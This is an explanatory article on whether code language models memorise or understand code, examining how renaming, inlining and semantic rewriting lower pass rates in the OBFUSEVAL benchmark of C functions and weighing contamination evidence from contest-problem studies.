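# Memorisation versus understanding in code models: what behaviour-preserving obfuscation shows

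## What obfuscation changes, and what a lower pass rate can mean

A code language model is a large language model trained partly or mainly on source code to write a function from a description, complete a half-written one, repair a bug or work out what a program will do. These models often do worse when someone changes how a program looks without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables or substituting another algorithm with the same result. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built the OBFUSEVAL benchmark in *Unseen Horizons* to measure this drop. They interpret it as a sign that a model is a "specialist in familiarity", which does well on code it has met often in training but may not have much skill beyond that. They may be right, but a score can fall after a rewrite for several reasons, some unrelated to memory.

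### How running code produces a score

Most scores for code models come from running the code they write. The benchmark supplies a task, usually a description and the first line of a function, and the model writes the function. A program called the test harness then runs it against unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the model's code passes every test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, defended this method by arguing that human developers judge code by tests too. It also supplied HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems that many later papers use.

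A model that gets the same prompt twice will usually write two different programs, so most papers report Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. The Codex paper estimates it by drawing n samples per task (200 in its experiments), counting the c that pass, and working out how often a random pick of k from those n would contain no success:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

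Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. If two of ten samples pass, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@5 is 78% for the same model on the same task, so comparisons only make sense at the same k. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses this estimator.

A pass rate also depends on the quality of the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and corrected reference solutions that were wrong. Almost every Pass@k result went down.

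Training data causes a different problem, which better tests can't fix. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, notes that code models learn from public sources such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, and describes HumanEval scores climbing from single digits to over 95%. Much of that climb is presumably real progress, but HumanEval's problems and solutions have been online since 2021, and even new code tends to resemble old code because programmers copy and adapt. A test harness records the same pass whether the model reasoned from the description, reproduced a solution it had stored, or adapted something similar it had seen many times.

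### One function in four versions

Semantics-preserving obfuscation changes a program's text to make it harder to recognise or read, but leaves its behaviour the same. The technique began as a way to protect software, and *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023) says it is used either to guard intellectual property or to hide malicious behaviour. Evaluators use it to get a program that the model has not seen, with tests that still apply.

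Take a small Python function that counts the leap years from `start` up to, but not including, `end`:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def count_leap_years(start, end):
    total = 0
    for year in range(start, end):
        if is_leap(year):
            total += 1
    return total
```

Renaming replaces the identifiers, the names that the programmer chose, and touches nothing else:

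```python
def f1(a):
    return a % 4 == 0 and (a % 100 != 0 or a % 400 == 0)

def f2(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in range(a, b):
        if f1(d):
            c += 1
    return c
```

Restructuring keeps the names and the logic but moves the parts around. Here the body of `is_leap` has gone into the place that used to call it, a step known as inlining:

```python
def count_leap_years(start, end):
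    total = 0
    for year in range(start, end):
        if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0):
            total += 1
    return total
```

Control-flow flattening is a harsher kind of restructuring. It cuts a function's body into numbered blocks, puts them inside one loop, and adds a variable that selects the next block, so the order of the lines no longer shows the order of execution.

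The last version reaches the same answer by different logic, with no loop at all:

```python
def count_leap_years(start, end):
    def up_to(y):
        return y // 4 - y // 100 + y // 400
    return max(0, up_to(end - 1) - up_to(start - 1))
```

For the years from 1999 up to 2005, all four return 2. The constants 4, 100 and 400 remain in every version, so anyone who knows the calendar rule or has seen a lot of leap-year code can still guess what the function is for. Obfuscation removes only some surface cues, which are features of the text that can change without affecting the behaviour. Renaming is by far the most common choice. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collected 94 different transformations from 28 publications, and 25 of the 28 publications renamed variables.

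### Five explanations of a drop

The size of a drop depends on whether it is stated in percentage points or relative to the starting value. On OBFUSEVAL, the average Pass@5 fell from 18.4% to 6.9% on functions that had undergone both renaming and restructuring. That is a drop of 11.5 percentage points, or 62.5% of the starting value. A model that went from 90% to 78.5% would lose the same 11.5 points but only about 13% of its starting value. The same point drop is therefore a larger relative drop when the baseline is lower, and two models can swap places in a robustness ranking depending on which measure it uses.

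At least five things could produce a fall like that, and several can act at once.

The model may have lost *verbatim recall*. Suppose the leap-year function is in a public repository and the model can reproduce it almost character for character when given the line `def count_leap_years(start, end):`. Obfuscation changes that line, which removes the trigger. Even if the model still reproduces the stored text, that text may call a helper that now has another name. This explanation applies only if the particular solution was in the training data, which outsiders can rarely check for a commercial model.

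A lower pass rate may also reflect lost *familiarity*. In this case the model has no stored copy of the function, but it was trained on thousands of loops over a variable called `year` and thousands of counters called `total`, and it continues ordinary-looking code more reliably than odd-looking code. Familiarity can help even with a function that someone wrote yesterday, so testing on new tasks rules out recall but not familiarity.

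Obfuscation also removes useful *information*. The name `is_leap` accurately describes what the function does. Without it, any solver has less information to work with, including one with no memory of the project.

The task may also have become intrinsically harder. Feng et al. (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, state that obfuscation's primary goal is to make code harder to understand, reverse engineer or analyse, and note that it complicates debugging and maintenance for people as well. A flattened function, for example, has more steps to trace than the original. But behaviour-preserving changes can also make some tasks easier, and an average drop in pass rate can hide this. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) describes a bug that the repair model RepairLlama could fix only after such a change had moved a long condition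 into its own variable, which the model then only had to negate. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites work on finding security flaws in which obfuscation sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped.

Finally, the *transformation or the harness may be faulty*. Hort and colleagues applied 39 published transformations that were supposed to preserve semantics to C and C++ functions, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. In the leap-year example, leaving out `max(0, ...)` would make the last version return −1 for the range from 2001 to 1999, where the original returns 0, and a test suite with no backwards range would miss the difference. Faults like these can lower a score by causing correct answers to fail. If the benchmark takes its answer key from the original program, a model that correctly predicts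 what the altered program does gets no credit. If a renaming script misses one call, correct code won't compile.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) guards against this by keeping an obfuscated variant only when its behaviour matches the original under the benchmark's own tests. This is sensible, but it can miss changes in behaviour that those tests don't cover. A proof is stronger, and Feng et al. point to one for control-flow flattening in CompCert, a C compiler that comes with formal proofs of correctness.

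A lower pass rate would support the "specialist" reading if it came from lost recall or lost familiarity. Lost information and added difficulty would also hurt a solver who had never seen any version of the code, so a drop from either cause would not support that reading. A drop caused by a faulty transformation reflects a flaw in the benchmark and gives no evidence about the model either way.

### Why names matter more in some tasks

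*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as communicating through two channels, structure and naming. Structure determines what the program does, and naming conveys what the programmer meant by it. How much a solver needs the naming depends on the task.

When a model writes code inside an existing project, it often relies on function names to tell what the existing code does. For example, a prompt might ask for `count_leap_years` and list three helpers that the model may call: `is_leap(year)`, `is_holiday(day)` and `is_weekend(day)`. The right choice is obvious. If the list instead reads `f1(a)`, `f2(a)` and `f3(a)`, and the prompt shows only these first lines, the model has no way to tell which helper is right. If the prompt also includes the function bodies, the model can work it out, but it has to read more code. A lower pass rate in this setting could therefore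 come entirely from lost information rather than from memorisation.

In output prediction, by contrast, the model reads a complete program and an input and must state the exact output. The names are logically irrelevant to this task because renaming them consistently leaves every step of the execution unchanged, except in programs that inspect their own names, which Python allows. Le and colleagues reasoned that scores should therefore hold steady if the models relied on structure alone, but the scores fell.

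That result rules out missing information, at least in the strict sense, as an explanation for the lower pass rate, but memorisation is not the only explanation left. A name like `total` also makes a value easier to follow through twenty steps, and a reader who has to follow `c` and `d` instead may make mistakes that have nothing to do with the training data. The choice of new name matters too. One of Le and colleagues' renamings calls a summing function `compute_max`, which adds false information as well as removing true information.

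### Where the method came from

The early studies tested models that are small and old by current standards. *COSET* (2019) used compiler optimisations and refactorings to gauge how stable neural models of code were. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 attack that swapped local variable names for random ones, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` for `buffer`, until a classifier changed its answer. The paper's own attack, ALERT, used names a person might plausibly choose, such as `queue`. On the task of spotting vulnerable code, it succeeded 53.62% of the time against CodeBERT and 76.95% against GraphCodeBERT, two models pre-trained on code. An attack searches for the most damaging name, so these rates are weak evidence of the effect of an ordinary renaming. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested code generation instead of classification,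 using over 30 random changes to descriptions, function names, syntax and layout. It counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on all five random variants of every change in a category. Under this rule, the HumanEval score of the 16-billion-parameter model CodeGen-16B-mono fell from 30.5% to 21.3% when function names changed, and from 54.9% to 15.9% when the syntax of half-finished code changed. Part of such a drop comes from requiring success on every variant.

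The most informative of the early studies asked for a single symbol. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, took Java functions, hid the comparison operator in a condition, and had the model fill it in. Then they swapped the two branches of the `if` statement, so that a correct `!=` had to become `==`. Over all samples GraphCodeBERT's accuracy went from 87.97% to 68.34%. Because they had the training corpus, they could also look up whether each condition had appeared in it:

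| Version of the condition found in the corpus | Share of samples | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, branches swapped | Point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35.37% | 93.91% | 87.16% | 6.75 |
| Swapped version only | 2.52% | 87.5% | 84.37% | 3.13 |
| Neither | 54.97% | 84.28% | 56.72% | 27.56 |
| Original only | 7.22% | 83.72% | 47.67% | 36.05 |

The largest fall in the table, from 83.72% to 47.67%, covers only about 7% of the samples. Stored copies of the original condition could account for roughly 8 points of that fall but hardly for the rest, because accuracy also fell by almost 28 points where neither version was in the corpus. Whether the *swapped* condition was in the corpus seems to matter more, since accuracy stayed above 84% where it was. The model may have done better on those conditions because they were familiar or because they were easier. Conditions common enough to turn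 up in a corpus are probably simpler on average, and the model was far worse at restoring `<=` than `!=` after the swap.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a robust representation of what code computes, and that a drop of nearly 20 points was compatible with this. Random guessing in proportion to how often each operator occurs never scored above 38%. Giving the variables uninformative names as well barely changed the share of functions on which GraphCodeBERT got both versions right (65.19% before, 64.64% after). Exchanging the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` becomes `b < a`, lowered its score by only about 3 points. They suggest that swapped branches are harder because the model has to process a much longer stretch of the code that follows.

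## OBFUSEVAL: 1,354 functions from five C projects

Programmers would ask a model to do much more than restore one comparison operator, the task in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. In OBFUSEVAL, the model has to write a whole function inside a working C project, then write it again after the researchers have changed the code around it. Zhang and colleagues, a group of fourteen at China's National University of Defense Technology, posted the paper in December 2024. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

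The OBFUSEVAL paper criticises earlier benchmarks drawn from real projects on three grounds. Their builders reworded the task descriptions but left the code unchanged, so a model might already have seen the answer in training. Collecting newer code only helps until the next model trains on it. Some benchmarks also gave the model exactly the helper functions it needed, which working programmers rarely get.

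### From pull requests to functions

Most existing datasets covered Java and Python, so Zhang and colleagues chose C. They wanted mature, well-maintained projects with thorough test suites, and picked five: redis (an in-memory database), libvips (image processing), lvgl (graphics for small embedded screens), libgit2 (a library version of the Git version-control system) and fluent (the log collector Fluent Bit).

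From these they took merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted. A pull request counted only if it also changed the project's test files, and a function counted only if the pull request modified it and the test suite exercised it. That left 1,354 functions out of 2,972 pull requests:

| Project | Merged pull requests that changed tests | Modified functions that the tests cover |
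|---|---|---|
| redis | 114 of 740 | 681 of 3,142 |
| libvips | 14 of 236 | 203 of 1,285 |
| lvgl | 36 of 1,718 | 303 of 1,447 |
| libgit2 | 17 of 118 | 78 of 618 |
| fluent | 46 of 160 | 89 of 419 |
| All five | 227 of 2,972 | 1,354 of 6,911 |

Zhang and colleagues chose code from May to December 2023 because the training data for the older GPT-4 version they tested ended in April 2023, and GPT-3.5's ended earlier. The other two models they tested may have been trained on some of this code.

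A function modified in 2023 may have been written much earlier. In libvips, 14 pull requests account for 1,285 modified functions, or about 92 each, which suggests that some were sweeping edits that changed each function only slightly. The paper's worked example, the redis function `addReplyBulkCString`, is much older than any of the models, since it appears in *LCOV* (2012), a redis test-coverage report from April of that year. So the date filter rules out training on a function's exact 2023 text, but a model may well have trained on an earlier version.

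### What goes into the prompt

Seven senior software engineers, each with at least five years of C experience, rewrote the functions' existing descriptions and wrote new ones where none existed. When two engineers disagreed, a third joined the discussion to settle it. The rewording was meant to stop a model from recognising a function by its original comment.

The model also needs information about which parts of the project it can use. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found more than 70% of functions depend on other code in their project. To find these dependencies, they parsed the source files and collected functions, global variables, macros and data structures, along with comments. They then compiled the code into LLVM's intermediate representation, a lower-level form of the program in which every function call is explicit, and matched the dependencies found there with the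 items collected from the source. For each real dependency, they added a similar one that the function doesn't need, to imitate the clutter of a real codebase.

OBFUSEVAL has two kinds of task. In *code generation*, the prompt contains the description, the dependencies and the function's first line, and the model writes the body. In *code completion*, the prompt also contains part of the body, and the model writes the rest. In both tasks, the instructions are to return only the function's code.

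### One redis function, rewritten

`addReplyBulkCString` sends a piece of text to a client, meaning a program connected to the database. If there is no text to send, it sends a null reply. Lightly reformatted and with comments added, the original is:

```c
void addReplyBulkCString(client *c, const char *s)  /* c receives the reply */
{
    if (s == NULL)        /* there is no text */
        addReplyNull(c);
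    else                  /* send the text and its length */
        addReplyBulkCBuffer(c, s, strlen(s));
}
```

The prompt for this function lists `addReplyNull` and `addReplyBulk` as available. `addReplyBulk` sends a Redis object instead of plain text. The original function never calls it, so it is probably one of the deliberate distractors.

*Symbol obfuscation* renames identifiers in both the target function and its dependencies. A script based on NLTK, a standard toolkit for processing English text, splits the identifiers into words and replaces them. Zhang and colleagues applied it to all 1,354 functions. In the example, `addReplyBulkCString` becomes `appendResponseBulkCString`, `addReplyNull` becomes `appendResponseNull`, and the type `client` becomes `ClientInfo`. Inside that type, `id` becomes `uniqueId` and `buf` becomes `buffer`.

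These new names mean nearly the same as the old ones, so the renamed function is about as easy to read as the original. The change is much milder than in the leap-year example, which used `f1` and `f2`. A harsher example in the same paper shortens `radius` to `r` and `pi` to `b`, so the benchmark may contain both styles. Zhang and colleagues say this step also rewrites the descriptions, but the description in the worked example is identical in every version.

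*Structure obfuscation* is inlining. A program built on LLVM finds the functions that the target calls and copies their bodies into it, adjusting the parameters to fit. Zhang and colleagues did this for 450 functions, partly because not every function has calls worth unfolding and partly because people had to check the results. Here the two helper calls disappear:

```c
    if (s == NULL) {
        if (c->resp == 2)            /* older protocol version */
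            addReplyProto(c, "$-1\r\n", 5);
        else                         /* newer protocol version */
            addReplyProto(c, "_\r\n", 3);
    } else {
        addReplyLongLongWithPrefix(c, strlen(s), '$');  /* length first */
        /* ... then the text */
    }
```

The strings in quotation marks are the bytes sent over the network. According to the Redis protocol specification, the server sends the length of such data before the data, so the last call writes `strlen(s)`.

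In a generation task the model never sees this body, but its list of helpers now has `addReplyProto` instead of `addReplyNull`. It can no longer send a null reply by calling a function named for the purpose, so it needs to know that a null reply is `$-1` in one version of the protocol and `_` in the other. The description gives neither code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that inlining can lengthen a function and so might affect the models' performance, but say they did not set out to make the code more complex.

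*Semantic obfuscation* replaces the logic with different logic that has the same result. People did this by hand, with a second check, for 159 functions, 106 of them from redis. In the example, the rewritten body first stores whether the text is missing and then selects what to send in a single expression:

```c
    const int isStringNull = (stringPtr == NULL);
    const char *response =
        (isStringNull && responseType == 2) ? "$-1\r\n"   /* older */
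        : isStringNull ? "_\r\n"                          /* newer */
        : stringPtr;
```

The benchmark uses this kind of rewriting only for completion, where the model gets some of the rewritten lines and has to continue the code in a way that fits them. In generation the function body is hidden, so changing its logic wouldn't change the prompt.

The printed example would not compile as shown, because its first line still declares the parameters as `c` and `s` while the body uses `customerPtr` and `stringPtr`. This may just be a slip in drawing the figure, but a mismatch like that in a real prompt would lower scores by itself.

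Zhang and colleagues also combined renaming with each of the other two methods. They never applied all three to the same function.

### How the models were scored

The test covered four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), two versions of GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 and January 2024), and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a code-specialised model. All ran on default settings.

For each answer, the harness replaces the original function with the model's, compiles the project in an isolated container, and runs the project's own tests for that function. Some tests in large projects fail at random, so Zhang and colleagues ran them at least five times per case. They report a compile pass rate and a test pass rate, both as Pass@5.

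Official test suites are a more realistic standard than a handful of benchmark examples, but they can still miss bugs. One redis function begins by returning immediately if a pointer called `myself` is null. A model's version omitted this check and still passed the tests, even though it could crash the program. Zhang and colleagues found this by reading a sample of the generated code, which they also used to classify compile errors.

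These models are now several generations old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.5 as its replacement. According to a user's reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, both GPT-4 versions had already gone offline in March 2026. Microsoft's *model retirements* lists 11 November 2025 as the retirement date for this GPT-3.5 version on Azure. The absolute scores below therefore reflect the models available in 2024, and nobody can simply rerun the experiment on the same commercial models.

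### The average results

Every kind of obfuscation lowered the average test pass rate:

| Task | Obfuscation | Functions | Compile pass rate | Test pass rate | Point drop (tests) | Relative drop (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Symbol | 1,354 | 36.9% → 27.5% | 21.1% → 15.8% | 5.3 | 25.1% |
| Generation | Structure | 450 | 36.3% → 29.7% | 18.4% → 12.5% | 5.9 | 32.1% |
| Generation | Symbol + structure | 450 | 36.3% → 20.4% | 18.4% → 6.9% | 11.5 | 62.5% |
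| Completion | Symbol | 1,354 | 28.6% → 25.4% | 20.0% → 15.2% | 4.8 | 24.0% |
| Completion | Semantic | 159 | 29.7% → 29.1% | 19.6% → 16.6% | 3.0 | 15.3% |
| Completion | Symbol + semantic | 159 | 29.7% → 26.6% | 19.6% → 15.6% | 4.0 | 20.4% |

Before obfuscation, the models produced a working function within five attempts for only about one task in five. They averaged 21.1% on generation and 20.0% on completion, so seeing part of the answer didn't help.

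Each "before" figure covers the same functions as the "after" figure next to it. The 450 functions chosen for inlining were harder than average even before obfuscation, so they need their own baseline of 18.4%. The 62.5% fall reported in the abstract uses that baseline. In their discussion, however, Zhang and colleagues compare the 6.9% for those 450 functions with the 21.1% for all functions, which overstates the fall.

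That 62.5% is also the most severe of six results. Renaming alone and inlining alone each lowered generation scores by between five and six points, and the two together lowered them by 11.5. The paper gives no renaming-only score for the 450 inlined functions, so readers can't directly check whether the two effects simply add up.

Renaming seems to lower scores mainly by causing compilation failures. Among generation tasks where at least one attempt compiled, roughly 57% also had an attempt that passed the tests, both before and after renaming. With inlining added, the code that compiled was also wrong more often, and this share fell from about 51% to 34%.

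Semantic obfuscation had the smallest effect, which is perhaps surprising because it changes the logic. Zhang and colleagues say this is because their rewrites were fairly simple. The sample is also very small outside redis. Fluent contributes 11 functions, libgit2 10 and lvgl 15, so a single function in fluent changes its pass rate by 9.1 percentage points. Across those three projects and all four models, semantic rewriting led to a net loss of three passes out of 144.

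### Five projects, five different drops

The averages in the table weight each project equally, although redis supplies half of the functions. When every function counts equally instead, renaming lowers the generation score by about 2.4 points (19.3% to 16.9%), a relative drop of 13%, which is about half the published figure. The headline result holds up better, with the score falling from 14.7% to 6.5%, a relative drop of 56%. In completion, the reweighting raises the relative drop from renaming to 29%.

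The weighting makes such a difference because the projects behave so differently:

| Project | Generation, symbol | Generation, symbol + structure | Completion, symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| redis | 14.3% → 13.9% (2.8% relative drop) | 10.9% → 3.8% (65.1%) | 18.7% → 11.4% (39.0%) |
| libvips | 23.8% → 21.2% (10.9%) | 22.4% → 15.2% (32.1%) | 20.7% → 18.9% (8.7%) |
| lvgl | 27.0% → 24.7% (8.5%) | 14.0% → 8.9% (36.4%) | 27.7% → 20.9% (24.5%) |
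| libgit2 | 19.9% → 9.0% (54.8%) | 18.1% → 3.1% (82.9%) | 13.8% → 11.5% (16.7%) |
| fluent | 20.8% → 10.1% (51.4%) | 26.7% → 3.3% (87.6%) | 19.1% → 13.2% (30.9%) |

Renaming barely changed the redis score in generation but cut the libgit2 score by more than half. In completion, however, redis had the largest relative drop of the five projects, so sensitivity to renaming depends on the task and not only on the project's code.

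DeepSeek accounts for part of the redis pattern. After renaming, its score on redis rose from 7.2% to 11.5% in generation, offsetting falls in the other three models, but fell from 24.8% to 4.0% in completion. The 4.0% figure, about 27 of the 681 redis functions, looks odd because DeepSeek solved about 34 when 106 of those functions had undergone semantic rewriting as well as renaming. A rewritten fragment could happen to reveal more about the answer, but an error in the run or the table seems at least as likely. Without DeepSeek, the relative drop for redis in completion would be about 16% instead of 39%.

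Another cell is certainly wrong. DeepSeek's test pass rate on the original versions of the 30 fluent functions chosen for inlining (16.7%) is higher than its compile pass rate (13.3%), but code that doesn't compile can't pass a test. The difference is one function, so it barely changes the average.

The zero scores are harder to dismiss. For the 32 libgit2 functions with both renaming and inlining, neither GPT-4 version produced any code that compiled in five attempts per function. Before obfuscation, they had produced code that compiled for about a third of the functions. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek got some of the same functions to compile, so the harness can't have been rejecting everything.

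### Where scores rose

The two result tables contain 120 comparisons, one for each combination of project, model and type of obfuscation. The test pass rate rose in ten of them. Some gains are tiny, like GPT-3.5's rise from 18.2% to 18.7% on renamed libvips functions, but others are as large as many of the drops. The November 2023 GPT-4 went from 15.5% to 20.7% on libvips after inlining, which is three more functions out of 58. On redis completion, the January 2024 GPT-4 improved from 17.9% to 24.5% after semantic rewriting, and to 25.5% when renaming was added.

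Half of the ten gains come from renaming in completion, and four of those five belong to GPT-3.5. Its score rose in redis, libvips, lvgl and fluent and stayed level in libgit2, raising its average from 11.3% to 13.9%. It is unclear why the weakest of the four models improved. Some of the new names may be clearer, as `buffer` is clearer than `buf`. The gains could also be noise, since the result tables have no error bars to show how much scores vary between runs.

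## Does familiarity explain the OBFUSEVAL drop?

Scores in OBFUSEVAL fall far more often than they rise, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the original scores were inflated. They argue that rewriting a function breaks its resemblance to code in the training data without changing the task, so any lost points must have come from that resemblance.

This argument doesn't require a model to have stored any particular function, but it assumes that obfuscation leaves the task unchanged, and that assumption is its weak point. OBFUSEVAL's criticism of how earlier benchmarks supply helper functions is mostly about realism. Its own prompts include unneeded helpers both before and after obfuscation, so those helpers can't explain the drop by themselves.

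The paper offers three pieces of evidence for the familiarity explanation: a pilot study on programming puzzles, the ranking of the models, and the compile errors.

### Old and new LeetCode problems

LeetCode is a website where people practise programming problems, often for job interviews. In their pilot, Zhang and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 90 problems from September to November 2018 and 127 from November 2023 to January 2024:

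| Model | 2018 problems solved | 2023–24 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 96.7% | 39.4% |

Adding solved examples to the prompt moved these figures by less than three points. The later problems came out after both models, so neither should have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, arguing that LeetCode doesn't deliberately make new problems harder, but they didn't match the two sets for difficulty.

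A larger comparison found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on newer problems. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) had the model try to solve 374 LeetCode problems from before 2022 and 354 later ones in five programming languages, with the same mix of easy, medium and hard problems in each set. LeetCode accepted 68.41% of the solutions for the older problems and 20.27% for the newer ones. The rate fell from 70.95% to 13.90% on medium problems and from 40.13% to 0.66% on hard ones.

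LeetCode's standard for a medium problem could still have drifted over the years. To avoid relying on that standard, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, studied problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. For problems released before September 2021, when the models' main training data ended, GPT-4 passed more tests on problems that appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty. Each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. For later problems the association vanished (an odds ratio of 1.000). If the frequently mentioned problems were simply easier, the association should have continued after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues can't exclude a hidden third factor,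 but this is good evidence that memory helps with contest problems.

It is less clear that the same thing happens with ordinary project code. Many people post solutions to the same contest problem, while a libvips function exists only in one project and its copies. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, sampled 384 Python functions from each year between 2018 and 2023 and had code models complete them. The models did not reliably do worse on functions from after their training cutoffs, and sometimes did better. The researchers suspect that AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot make contamination worse. That could help explain the result, since code that another model helped write may be easier for a model to continue.

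*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found only a small gap with much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On data-science tasks taken from Stack Overflow, pass rates were on average 3.5% lower for questions asked after June 2024. This is weak evidence about memory, because those two models came out well over a year after that date and may have trained on both groups of questions, and the later group has only 96 tasks.

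Another reason not to rely too heavily on LeetCode is that models seem to fail differently there. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, compile and runtime errors were about as common on new problems as on old ones (roughly 16% and 13%). Most of the difference came from code that ran but gave wrong answers, which rose from 17% to 58%. Renaming in OBFUSEVAL mainly stops code from compiling. Some contrast is natural, because a standalone puzzle gives a model few project-specific names to get wrong. Still, the two drops look different enough that evidence about the cause of one doesn't settle the cause of the other.

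Zhang and colleagues also did not obfuscate any problems in the pilot, so they did not test whether rewriting removes the benefit of memory. If it does, rewriting should make a 2018 problem much harder for the model, but not a 2024 problem.

### Did the models that could have seen the code lose more?

OBFUSEVAL allows a more direct test, because its functions date from May to December 2023 and the four models' training data ended at different times. GPT-3.5's data ended in September 2021, according to *EvoCodeBench* (2024), and OpenAI gave April 2023 as the cutoff for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. So neither model had trained on the 2023 text of these functions.

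The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo may have been trained on the functions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* lists a cutoff of 1 December 2023, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* lists the same month for the January version. It is less clear how many of the functions DeepSeek was trained on. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports collecting public repositories created before November 2023. That date limits when the repositories were created, not when their functions were written, so the training data could have included many of the functions but not necessarily all.

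If memory of the target functions had inflated the original scores, the last two models' scores should drop more when the code changes. The table shows each model's relative drop in test pass rate on the generation task, recomputed from the published results. "By project" weights the five projects equally, as the paper's averages do, and "by function" weights every function equally.

| Model | Training data ends | Symbol, by project | Symbol, by function | Symbol + structure, by project | Symbol + structure, by function |
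|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 25% | 17% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | April 2023 | 27% | 12% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | December 2023 | 32% | 19% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | about November 2023 | 17% | 0% | 49% | 41% |

DeepSeek, which may have seen much of the code, has the smallest drop in every column. Its odd gain on redis explains part of this, but even without redis, its drop from renaming is 22%, compared with 26% to 35% for the other models.

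The two GPT-4 versions make the fairest comparison because they are so closely related. The January version, which could have seen the functions, lost slightly more than the November version in three of the four columns. In the fourth, completion, renaming lowered the January version's score by only 18%, compared with 34% for the November version. DeepSeek had the largest drop in completion, at 43%, though a suspicious redis score accounts for some of that, while GPT-3.5 improved by 23%. Exposure to the target functions therefore does not consistently predict the drop, but with only four models and no error bars, a small effect could have gone undetected.

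The choice of weights also matters for the familiarity argument, because libgit2 and fluent supply 12% of the functions but about 80% of the published average drop from renaming. That drop roughly halves when every function counts equally. Redis is probably the best known of the five projects, so familiarity should matter most there. But renaming lowered scores less on Redis than on any other project in generation, and more than on any other in completion.

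Familiarity could still explain the drop, because all four models may have known these projects, whatever their cutoff dates. Some of the functions existed long before 2023, and the edits may have changed them very little. If GPT-3.5 had already seen nearly the same code as the later models, we would expect similar drops.

But if every model knew the projects, as this reply assumes, OBFUSEVAL can't test the idea, because its only test is to compare exposed models with unexposed ones. Widespread verbatim recall also fits poorly with the original scores, since models that could reproduce these functions should have solved far more than a fifth of them in five attempts. Some memorised versions would fail because the code had since changed, but that can hardly account for the other four fifths. The models may well have had looser knowledge, such as the usual naming and structure of redis code.

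### The ranking and the compile errors

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the models' ranking is more stable after obfuscation, with the January GPT-4 first, followed by DeepSeek, the November GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They take this as further proof that testing on obfuscated code measures ability more accurately.

In generation, the published averages follow this order under all three kinds of obfuscation, but the margins are tiny. After renaming, the top two models score 17.28% and 17.26%. After renaming and inlining together, the top three solve about 32, 31 and 30 of the 450 functions. If every function counts equally, the November GPT-4 overtakes DeepSeek after renaming alone and after inlining alone.

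The order also doesn't hold in completion. DeepSeek comes last after renaming and first after semantic rewriting, and the claimed order returns only when the two are combined. Even a stable order wouldn't show that obfuscation had removed the benefit of memory, because a test can rank models consistently if it is hard for all of them in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues found that 30.56% of the compile errors were calls to undeclared functions, and another 19.87% were attempts to use a member of a data structure that didn't exist. They suggest that the models had seen similarly named functions and structures in training and used those instead of the ones in the prompt.

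That could be right. If a renamed prompt contains `appendResponseNull` and the model calls `addReplyNull`, the name in the real redis code, the model is very likely drawing on what it remembers of redis. But a model might also call `sendNullReply`, a plausible name that appears in neither version. The compiler reports the same kind of error in both cases, and it would also do so if a renaming script changed a function's name in the prompt but missed it in the project.

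The published breakdown does not separate these cases, or errors before obfuscation from errors after it. Many of the errors may have nothing to do with renaming, because 63% of generation tasks yielded no compiling code even on the originals. The paper also doesn't report how often the failed code used the project's original names, which would be very informative because renaming causes most of its additional failures at the compile stage. If those names appeared often in answers to renamed prompts, Zhang and colleagues would have much stronger evidence for their reading.

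### What inlining adds to the task

Inlining can make a task harder even for a solver with no memory of the project. Zhang and colleagues accept that it may affect performance. Yet one of their reasons for arguing that obfuscation makes code less familiar is that they "did not deliberately increase the difficulty", which doesn't rule out an unintended increase.

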